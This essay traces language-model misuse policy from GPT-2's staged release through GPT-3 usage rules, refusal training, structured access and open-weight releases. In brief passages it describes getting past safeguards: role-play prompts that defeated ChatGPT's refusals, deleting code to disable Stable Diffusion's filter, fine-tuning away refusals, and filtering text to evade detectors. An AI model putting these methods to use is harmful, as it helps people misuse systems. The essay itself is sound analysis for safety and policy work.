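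The imitation was uneven. Output from the white supremacist model attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to Islam, probably because one of the manifestos quoted anti-Christian arguments to rebut them. A sample from the anarchist model was a dry discussion of income inequality in different countries.

Three researchers with programming skills and early access to GPT-2 produced text that sounded like extremist propaganda. OpenAI summarised their work as showing that extremist groups "can use GPT-2 for misuse". The researchers did not test whether such text would recruit anyone, or whether extremist groups, which already had plenty of human writers, wanted it. They planned to ask experts and ordinary readers to tell real extremist texts from generated ones, but had not done so when OpenAI made its decision.

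### Could anyone detect it?

If websites could reliably recognise text from GPT-2, releasing the model would be less risky. OpenAI built a detector by training another language model, RoBERTa, on human writing and GPT-2's output. The detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy.

OpenAI did not think the detector was accurate enough for a website to rely on by itself. An example shows why. Suppose that a site receives a million posts, 10,000 of them from GPT-2, and that the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 9,500 posts from GPT-2 and 49,500 by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be by people. OpenAI's own test did not have this problem because half of the texts in it came from GPT-2.

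The 95% figure also depended on favourable conditions. Accuracy passed 90% only for texts of about 70 words or more, which is longer than many social media posts. It also varied with how GPT-2 chose each word, and a detector trained on text produced one way sometimes did little better than chance on text produced another way. Text from larger models was harder to detect, so OpenAI expected detection to become more difficult. It published the detector to help other researchers, but acknowledged that this would also help people trying to evade it.

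Solaiman and colleagues recommended that websites also use information about the account behind a post, such as how fast it writes or how many other accounts share its internet address. Such information works equally well against human trolls, and large platforms were already using it.

The Middlebury team tested a different detector, released with a rival model called GROVER. It missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but rarely misclassified human writing as machine-generated. They argued that if it flagged just one or two per cent of an account's posts, experts could reasonably suspect the use of a language model. That inference requires a false alarm rate well below one per cent, and their sample was too small to establish that.

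### Was anyone misusing it?

OpenAI also looked for real misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and by talking to security experts. It divided potential attackers into people with little skill, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as those backed by governments.

"Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models", OpenAI's report on the staged release, described discussions of misusing GPT-2. Most took place soon after the announcement, and the report attributed them to press coverage. These discussions had declined by mid-May. The participants seemed to know little about machine learning, and none appeared to be writing code. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

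This was useful evidence about amateurs who plan in public, but much weaker evidence about capable attackers, who have no reason to do so. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that their methods could miss sophisticated criminals and governments. They mentioned, without giving details, that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The full model was also unavailable to the public for almost the whole period, so its absence from the forums could not show what would happen after release.

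They also predicted that someone would have an incentive to build an easy-to-use public service for producing text in bulk, because it was still hard to get convincing messages out of GPT-2 without a person checking them. Such a service would make misuse possible for people with no skill.

### The objections and the copies

Many AI researchers disliked the decision from the start. In *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark recalled that critics saw it as strange marketing for a trinket, as a breach of academic norms by a laboratory with "open" in its name, or as young people making claims about a world they did not understand.

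The way OpenAI announced GPT-2 encouraged the first suspicion. The company had demonstrated the model to a few news outlets, as Beatrice Nolan recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), while most researchers could not examine it. Specialists also pointed out that the model's design was not especially new. Most of the improvement came from more data and computing power.

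The argument about norms was that other scientists cannot check or build on a model they do not have. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release it. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He thought the greatest danger was astroturfing, or faking popular support for a cause. Near-identical wording had exposed a campaign that flooded an American regulator with fake comments on internet regulation, but a language model could write thousands of short comments that all differed.

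Zelikman also answered people who said that the public would adapt, as it had to doctored photographs. Photographs usually support a claim, he wrote, whereas people make almost all their claims in words. He disliked each adaptation he considered. Websites could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymity, or people could listen only to those they already trusted, which would strengthen echo chambers.

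The most practical objection was that anyone determined enough could copy the model. Zelikman agreed, and expected a copy online within a few months. He also conceded that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from such a model, could easily build their own. He still thought the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond and give researchers practice making such decisions before the stakes rose.

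Others copied GPT-2 about as quickly as he had expected. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, built his own version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August 2019 two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published theirs. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that the two wanted to show that a malicious person could do the same, which would make partial publication futile. He also compared OpenAI's timetable with that of computer security, where researchers who find a flaw often wait only about a month before publishing it.

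Other groups built their own models. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI designed GROVER to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They released it in stages, sending the larger versions to researchers who asked, and published everything a few months later. Salesforce released CTRL, which let users steer the style of its text. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, had first criticised OpenAI, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When he released his own, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason to let more researchers study them.

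By November, withholding GPT-2 no longer kept much from anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its timetable to give the field a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI had said at the outset that the delay could only gain time, so the copies do not show that it failed. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what people did with the time, which mainly produced a handful of small studies, a detector and a long argument about publication.

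### Two retrospectives

Clark, who had left to help found the rival laboratory Anthropic, revisited the episode in his newsletter in 2024. He concluded that all the malicious uses OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released years later, and that they had so far been less serious than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been one OpenAI did not list, filling the web with low-grade text for money.

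He gave two reasons for the bad timing. The first was that OpenAI had imagined what an evil version of itself would do with the model, but very few organisations have OpenAI's skills. The second was that large-scale misuse required products that anyone could use, such as ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues had identified this condition in 2019 but could not say when it would be met.

Clark also thought that OpenAI had run too few experiments. For example, it had warned that people might use GPT-2 to impersonate others without testing whether they could. He considered the study of synthetic news a helpful exception. He thought that even if OpenAI had succeeded in restricting such models, the restrictions would not have lasted. He put the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $50,000, doubled it to be cautious, and estimated that the same job cost between $250 and $500 in 2024. On those figures,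 the price had fallen at least a hundredfold in five years.

He also suggested that withholding GPT-2 had made people copy it. He suspected that fewer groups would have wanted to prove OpenAI wrong if it had published the model, and he named GROVER, CTRL and the Brown students' model as examples. This explanation fits the Brown students well, since they said as much, but it fits GROVER less well because its team shared OpenAI's worries and also released its model in steps.

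An email that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sent to its board in October 2022 offers some indirect support for Clark's idea. A lawsuit later made it public, and Willison (2026) quotes it. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did, because this "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models". He was thinking about competition rather than safety, but he expected the reaction Clark described.

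In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It had therefore thought that the only way to prepare was to practise on existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and it gave GPT-2 as an example. It now expected steady progress and favoured "iterative deployment", in which a company releases each system, learns from how people use it, and improves the next.

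Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote on X that the release of GPT-2 had been entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had published it in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said "none of" the caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI. Nolan reported Brundage's wider concern that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

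The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI justified its decision by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and never mentioned a sudden leap to AGI. However, OpenAI was right that the decision was partly meant as practice. In the original announcement, it quoted its charter, said it expected such concerns to grow, and offered the release as a case study for later decisions. Brundage's description is also slightly oversimplified, because OpenAI did not announce the later steps until May.

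The writer Zvi Mowshowitz defended the original caution in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that nobody knew in 2019 what people would do with the full model, and that the worries look silly only in hindsight. He also argued that a company that publishes a model in full can no longer switch it off if something goes wrong. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI as saying that it "didn't release the model". OpenAI's post now reads "initially didn't release", so the company seems to have corrected at least that part.

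In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) moved closer to Brundage on one point, calling the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but crediting it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. By then OpenAI had also become less concerned about the harm it had feared in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported in April of that year that the company's safety framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In 2026, however, laboratories again held models back, this time because of the models' hacking abilities.

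### When publishing helps attackers

The dispute over GPT-2 raised the general question of when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. In a 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe described the factors that determine the answer.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered or obtained the same knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill or money to use it. Publication therefore gives the most help to attackers who can apply a result but could not have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain if they learn something new, if the publication brings more people to work on the problem, and if those people can find a solution that is easy to spread. The more harm an attack could do, the more it matters whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

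If a laboratory publishes the trained parameters of a text generator like GPT-2, some malicious users gain more than others. A government propaganda agency may have researchers who could build such a model, so it gains little. Someone who cannot program also gains little, at least until others turn the model into a simple product. A small business that sells fake reviews could gain more, because it might have a programmer but no money to train a large model itself.

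A large social media company, the obvious defender, employs many AI researchers and probably does not need to be warned about machine-written posts. It could use the published model to train a detector, which was one of the GROVER team's main arguments for publishing. But someone posting machine-written reviews could run the same detector and post only the reviews that pass. The GROVER team found that text filtered this way was harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples of it.

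The remaining defence is to warn the public to trust less of what it reads. This is slow, leaves each reader with a problem that may have no good solution, and makes people doubt true statements as well. In this example the attacker gains more than the defender, whereas with software flaws the defender usually gains more.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not conclude that researchers should withhold all such work, because they had deliberately left out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories. Their method also makes it easier to determine the direction of an effect than its size. GPT-2 has been freely available since November 2019, and there is little sign that it did much harm, perhaps because its text was too unreliable to be of much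 use even to sellers of fake reviews.

Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable claim is that researchers should ignore the argument that someone else will publish soon anyway. The Brown students relied on this argument, and OpenAI gave it some weight in May 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the next. But a laboratory acting alone does not decide for the field. OpenAI could not make Salesforce wait, and Solaiman and colleagues had mostly been unable to find out how far other groups had got with their copies of GPT-2.

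### New norms for publication

A shared rule would have solved that problem, and several organisations tried to write one. In March 2019 OpenAI held a discussion with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. A longer project followed and produced *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations.

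The Partnership asked researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work and to discuss them as a normal part of research. It asked research managers to consider those consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who noticed bad ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate review for risky papers. The recommendations covered accidents and other unintended harm as well as misuse. They were voluntary and left each group to decide when a result was too dangerous to publish.

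NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, had already gone further. It required every paper for its 2020 meeting to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible effects on society. Authors who thought this did not apply to their work could say so. The conference also had ethics specialists look at some of the papers that reviewers had flagged.

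In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues, who collected and analysed the 2020 statements, concluded that authors had needed better incentives and clearer guidance. Timing was also a problem, because researchers who are submitting a paper have finished the work and want to publish it, so they have little reason to dwell on how someone might abuse it.

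Staged release remained one option among several. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had led the 2019 report, noted that some people still recommended it and described what could go wrong. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the model, but someone leaked the model after 12 days. The neutral board that the Stanford group proposed did not become normal practice.

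OpenAI stopped publishing the parameters of its language models, starting with GPT-3, and did not publish any again until August 2025, when it released a model in two sizes (Fortune, 2025).

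## The GPT-3 service and the first usage policies, 2020–2022

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. To make GPT-2 imitate extremist propaganda, the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned it on manifestos and speeches, but GPT-3 could work from a few examples in the prompt. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), the Middlebury centre reported that a few tweets, forum threads or emails were enough for the model to pick up a pattern, and that anyone with access to a hosted copy could prompt it this way without technical knowledge.

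OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), an arrangement that the 2018 report had called central access licensing. A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets back the model's continuation. OpenAI had only had to decide whether and when to publish each version of GPT-2. With GPT-3, it had to decide who could use the model and for what, and it could change those decisions later. They grew into a usage policy, which is a provider's set of rules on what customers may do with a model.

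### Who might misuse GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), includes a section on deliberate misuse. The section follows a method from security risk assessment and covers possible harmful uses, who might attempt them, and what would make the attempt worthwhile.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, predicted that better language models would make spam, phishing, misinformation and fraudulent student essays cheaper to produce, as the 2018 report had for phishing. It noted with concern that people already found it hard to tell several paragraphs by GPT-3 from human writing.

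"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, sorted attackers by skill and resources, as OpenAI had done for GPT-2. On the forums it still monitored, OpenAI had found fewer experiments with misuse since a surge of discussion in 2019, and no successful deployments. It also consulted professional threat analysts about highly skilled groups, such as those with state backing. The analysts had seen no discernible change in those groups' operations since GPT-2's release, and they doubted that language models were yet worth a large investment. As with GPT-2, these observations predated the model's release, so they were weak evidence about what misuse it would attract.

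The researchers thought the models' unreliability was holding attackers back. If a propaganda bot writes 1,000 posts a day and 99% of them make sense, somebody still has to read all 1,000 to find the ten that would expose it, so the operation saves less labour than it seems to. The researchers suspected that developers would eventually make models consistent and steerable enough to be more attractive to malicious users.

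Even so, OpenAI had to write its rules before anyone knew which malicious users to plan for. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, left open whether to worry more about businesses producing cheap spam or governments producing persuasive disinformation.

### Rules for customers

The service opened as a private beta for customers OpenAI had approved. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) promised to end access for "obviously harmful use-cases" and named harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing. It gave three reasons for selling a service instead of publishing the model. Sales would help pay for its research, and few organisations could afford to run so large a model themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by withdrawing access, which nobody can do once a model is public.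 OpenAI stood to profit from the arrangement it defended as safer, but its point about withdrawing access holds regardless of its motives.

By September 2020, OpenAI was also reviewing every application before it went live. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. Open-endedness mattered because a product that turns any request into any amount of text is easy to abuse. OpenAI suggested limiting the topics or the length of the text, filtering inputs and outputs, or having a person check the results.

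*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer might build a chatbot that only answers questions about mathematics. The developer's software inserts each user's question into a template containing two mathematical questions with their answers, followed by a question about an American election with a polite refusal. GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern, so it should answer mathematical questions and decline others. OpenAI could check the text that reached its computers to see whether the developer had kept to the plan.

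The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to early 2021. Combined with the company's announcements, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Private beta opens, with a ban on obviously harmful uses |
| February 2021 | OpenAI clarifies that customers may not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts |
| August 2021 | OpenAI adds guidance on generating code, the task of its new model Codex |
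| November 2021 | The waiting list ends, and OpenAI publishes a list of prohibited content |
| October 2022 | Developers no longer have to wait for approval if they follow the rules |
| 9 November 2022 | Developers no longer have to register their applications, and OpenAI relies on automated and manual monitoring |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT opens to the public |

When OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list, it said better safeguards had made this possible, including a free content filter for developers. It prohibited nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. The list did not mention biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI said it banned some material, such as adult content, because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones.

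Over these two years OpenAI moved from approving applications in advance to monitoring how people used them. This let far more people use the models, but OpenAI would often learn of a harmful application only after it was running. OpenAI completed the change in November 2022 by releasing ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot. Shevlane had reported that the company was keen to stop its customers from building such chatbots.

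### The abuse that OpenAI found

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and seven co-authors, reported that OpenAI had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 in the service's first two years. OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems mainly around risks it expected from earlier research, such as misleading political content, but people were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes. These included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in OpenAI's risk assessments.

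OpenAI capped the length of the text that GPT-3 would produce because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study with longer limits then showed that the cap had little effect on violations of the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger, because they can draw attention to misleading material that already exists. OpenAI also limited how fast customers could use the service, and this safeguard unexpectedly helped honest customers control their spending.

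OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. Academic tests were of limited help, partly because they often used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike the ones real customers wrote.

This account was the first substantial public evidence from inside such a service, but OpenAI published no breakdown of the cases. The company could count only the people it caught, and a careful propagandist is harder to catch than someone advertising miracle cures. Its rules may also have deterred propagandists, who knew OpenAI was looking for them. The evidence therefore shows that the forecast had left out a lot of ordinary abuse, but it cannot establish how much disinformation there was.

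### AI Dungeon and the cost of filtering

One kind of abuse led to a public dispute between OpenAI, its customer Latitude and Latitude's users. Latitude, a Utah company, made AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a player types what a character does and a language model writes what happens next. It launched the game in December 2019 with GPT-2 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI used the game in its marketing, and exempted Latitude from the content filters it required of most customers, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

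OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were prompting AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children, and that it told the game's developer, Latitude, to act immediately. Latitude, however, writes in *OpenAI and Filters* that it noticed players publishing such stories and approached OpenAI. It agreed with the ban that followed, but hurriedly built its own filter rather than adopt OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

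The filter worked badly. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without setting off a warning, and an automated system banned some people by mistake. Latitude's staff also read stories that the filter had flagged, which many players considered an invasion of privacy, especially those who wrote erotic fiction about adults. One player who had found a security flaw that exposed everyone's stories analysed 188,000 of them and found sexually explicit words in 31%. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from as high as 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI generated content*.

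Latitude later found that the game had produced some of the offending passages unprompted, because unsafe material was present both in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune the model and in the training data for OpenAI's own model. Some players lost their accounts for sentences the software had written. This made misuse harder to distinguish from accident, because a reader cannot always tell from a record of a conversation whether the user or the model took it in a harmful direction.

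In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' unpublished stories and agreed with OpenAI on a system that flagged fewer innocent stories. Latitude later changed its main supplier. Some players had already moved to NovelAI, a rival that ran on openly published models from EleutherAI. EleutherAI's founders included Connor Leahy, the student who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2. The ban itself met little opposition, even from Latitude. The problems came from enforcing it with a crude filter on a tight deadline, and they mostly affected people who had done nothing wrong.

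### From obedience to refusal

In June 2022, OpenAI and two other sellers of language models, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published a short set of recommendations called *Best practices for deploying language models*. Under "Prohibit misuse", the companies recommended setting usage rules and enforcing them through measures such as rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications. Under "Mitigate unintentional harm", they recommended testing models, reducing bias in the training data, and using human feedback to make models behave more safely. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support.

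Researchers were already finding that training could make a model refuse a malicious user, although under this division companies deal with misuse through rules and with accidents through training.

Anthropic had made the idea explicit six months earlier. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an AI system as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Helpful meant attempting the task that the user sets, and harmless included politely refusing to help with a dangerous act such as building a bomb, ideally even when the user disguises the request. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the two would conflict. "Alignment" had mostly meant getting a system to do what its operators want, but under this definition an aligned system sometimes refuses.

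Askell and colleagues first tried showing a model 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before each real conversation. None of the examples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. The researchers expected this method to have significant limits, and Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to training models on human judgements.

OpenAI's version was InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of many more prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate program that gives any answer a score.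 The scores have a definite meaning:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The chance is 50% if the two scores are equal and about 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the contractors' choices. In the final step, the language model answers thousands of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and training changes the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from the version that imitated the contractors, since it might otherwise produce strange answers that the reward model overrates.

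Whether the model obeys a harmful request depends on which answers people prefer, not on the procedure itself. If they rank a refusal above a recipe for a bomb, the reward model gives refusals higher scores and the language model learns to refuse. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training, because deciding when a model should refuse was difficult and they wanted to leave it for later. They had tried asking contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about how someone would use the text.

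The resulting model followed instructions much more reliably. Contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but when asked to be toxic, it produced much more. Ouyang and colleagues thought following harmful instructions was perhaps their model's greatest limitation. A model that follows instructions better is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm, as Bostrom had warned about oracles. They noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse, and planned to try this next.

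In April 2022, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes training models to be both helpful and harmless and updating them about once a week with new human judgements. Anthropic collected the judgements about harm through red teaming, in which paid workers tried to get a model to say something harmful and marked which of two replies was worse. The training then steered the model towards the less harmful kind of reply.

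That August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published almost 39,000 of these attempted attacks so that other researchers could study them. They compared several kinds of model at three sizes. Models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while a plain language model did not. Another method, which generated many replies and showed only the least harmful, gave the best protection at every size, but often because the replies were evasive. The attackers were hired workers with limited time, and much of what they got the models to produce was offensive language, so the results are weak evidence of what determined criminals could do.

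The methods for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, came from alignment research. Paul Christiano and others had developed learning from human feedback as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 review of misuse that long-term alignment problems, rather than commercial considerations, had originally motivated InstructGPT. The same methods now gave products a safeguard against misuse by their users, of the kind Bostrom had sketched for oracles.

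ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained in much the same way as InstructGPT, refused many harmful requests at launch. Within days, users got around its refusals by asking it to play a character or write fiction.

### The case for structured access

Another weakness of refusal training is that anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it again until it stops refusing. Shevlane concluded that work on safe AI systems loses much of its value if developers share those systems in a form that others can modify. He called the alternative "structured access", which means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the model itself. The developer limits what people can do with the system and prevents them from getting around those limits by altering or rebuilding it.

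Shevlane's argument depends on the difference between information and tools. A file of model parameters is information that people can copy, but on a suitable computer it is also a tool. The debate over GPT-2 had been about how much information to release. He thought that limiting information could never separate good uses from bad, because people who know enough to run a model for one purpose can run it for any other. Microsoft researchers had shown the problem when they published a chatbot called DialoGPT but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text, because the chatbot's replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found substitute code online and could use it for anything. A service lets people use the tool without giving them that information, much as some laboratories make DNA to order and screen each request.

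A developer that runs a service can also correct mistakes. It can monitor use, give more access to customers it trusts, and remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous. GPT-2 was never an example of structured access by this standard, because OpenAI could not control any version once it was released.

Participants in the 2017 workshop had already objected that this makes the developer very powerful. The developer may also have a commercial interest in its decisions. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules that developers apply. He also doubted that publishing models spreads power. He argued that it lets each person use a model but gives them no say in how others use it, and that the least powerful people do not necessarily gain the most. For example, the police would still make the arrests if handcuffs became widely available, and employees cannot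 use workplace surveillance software to monitor their employer.

The analogy suits surveillance better than writing. A language model gives a student or a small business help with writing that only an organisation with staff used to have. The suggested outside rules were also largely hypothetical at the time. When OpenAI gave Latitude its ultimatum, Latitude and its players had no regulator or independent body to appeal to.

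### How much legitimate use to give up

Even a well-run service has to decide how many honest users to inconvenience to stop a dishonest one. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and proposed estimating it by multiplying two ratios.

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio measures how precisely a safeguard separates misuse from legitimate use. It is the share of misuses the safeguard catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, adjusted for how much it affects each. (Anderljung and Hazell's verbal definition inverts this ratio, but their formula matches the one given here.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the safeguard prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside its running cost.

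Suppose that there is one misuse for every 100 legitimate uses, and that each misuse does 20 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is 0.2, so the model does five times as much good as harm. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 6, so the filter prevents six times as much harm as the good it blocks. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI program for recognising machine-written text that correctly flagged 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter with the same rates would have a targetedness ratio of about 2.9 and a product of about 0.6, so it would do more harm than good.

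Filters at the time were often imprecise. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A filter might block any mention of "breast stroke" but allow a picture of a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Anderljung and Hazell thought a precise filter for phishing was unlikely, because a fraudulent message can look just like a marketing email. They suggested that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests from the same user.

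Anderljung and Hazell generally preferred to act later, by limiting the harm from misuse or punishing those responsible, because more facts are known by then. In 2019, for instance, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to send 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, and officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed their source. Partly in response, the US government's website for public comments added tests to keep out automated submissions. But Anderljung and Hazell thought restricting a capability was justified when later measures would not be enough, when the harm would be very large, or when the restriction would hardly affect honest users. They applied this reasoning to software that can design new poisons, since nobody can reliably contain a chemical attack after it has started.

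Their ratios make the disagreement easier to state, but calculating them requires data, and no provider had published the share of requests that were malicious. People also disagree about how much harm a racist story does if only its author reads it.

### The open releases of 2022

In the summer of 2022, two groups rejected the idea that a company should control access to a model. In July, BigScience, a project of over 1,000 researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, published BLOOM, a language model about the same size as GPT-3. The researchers had used a French public supercomputer to train it on text in 46 human languages. In August, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had already leaked. Both models had open weights, meaning that anyone could download and modify the trained parameters.

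Defenders of openly released models made several arguments. BigScience objected that a few rich companies were building the most important language models, mostly for English, and that other scientists could not examine them properly. Researchers cannot study a model's training data or internal workings through a service that returns only text. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, accused those who wanted to restrict image generators of being paternalistic and not trusting society. He accepted that some people would behave badly, but thought the technology would spread anyway. Running a model on one's own computer also protected privacy, because nobody else could read the stories people wrote with it.

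BigScience wrote a licence that prohibits thirteen uses of its model, including spreading falsehoods to harm others, impersonating people, giving medical advice, and presenting generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. Stable Diffusion had a similar licence. Traditional supporters of open source disliked such terms because the accepted definition of open-source software forbids restrictions on use.

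BigScience's rules for BLOOM resemble OpenAI's, but BigScience could not see how people used the model or switch it off. It could only sue violators it managed to find. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company with a reputation and assets, but it does little to deter an anonymous harasser.

BLOOM was too large to run on an ordinary computer, and there is little sign that it became popular with malicious users. Stable Diffusion, however, ran on a good home graphics card. Anderljung and Hazell noted that users could disable the safety filter in early versions by deleting a few lines of code. In September 2022, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo called for an investigation into the model's misuse for violent and pornographic images. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for the next major version, but it could not recall the copies of earlier versions that people already had.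 In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available image software to make sexual images of children.

This supports Shevlane's warning that a developer cannot take back what it has published. BLOOM's quieter history suggests that the risk depends heavily on what a model can do and how cheaply people can run it. The later debate over open weights focused on how much a model adds to the tools people already have, especially in biology.

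### Usage policies in 2026

OpenAI's rules that took effect on 20 November 2026 still forbid spam, harassment and political campaigning. They now also explicitly forbid developing weapons, including biological, chemical and nuclear ones, as well as malicious hacking and attempts to get around the company's safeguards. Some customers again need advance approval, such as police forces, intelligence agencies, and businesses that resell direct access to the models. OpenAI can make exceptions for particular partners.

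The policy also bans using OpenAI's models or their output to train substitutes for them. OpenAI argues that such training can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The rule also protects the company from competitors, and outsiders cannot easily tell which purpose matters more to OpenAI.

Enforcement has become a specialised job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance, propaganda and biological misuse. Some were run by suspected state-sponsored groups, a kind of attacker that had shown no visible interest in language models in 2020. Like OpenAI in 2022, Anthropic can describe only the cases it caught, and it says it chose the most notable ones.

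## Biological uplift, 2022–2023

Neither the 2018 report nor OpenAI's 2021 list of prohibited content covered biological weapons. But in July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive warned the US Senate that people might use AI to cause mass destruction, and he described the danger from biology at greater length than any other.

Biological misuse drew concern partly because language models had improved at science. Their training data included research papers, and by 2023 they could answer technical questions that GPT-2 could not. Biology also stood out for its possible death toll, because an infectious disease can spread between people without further effort by the attacker.

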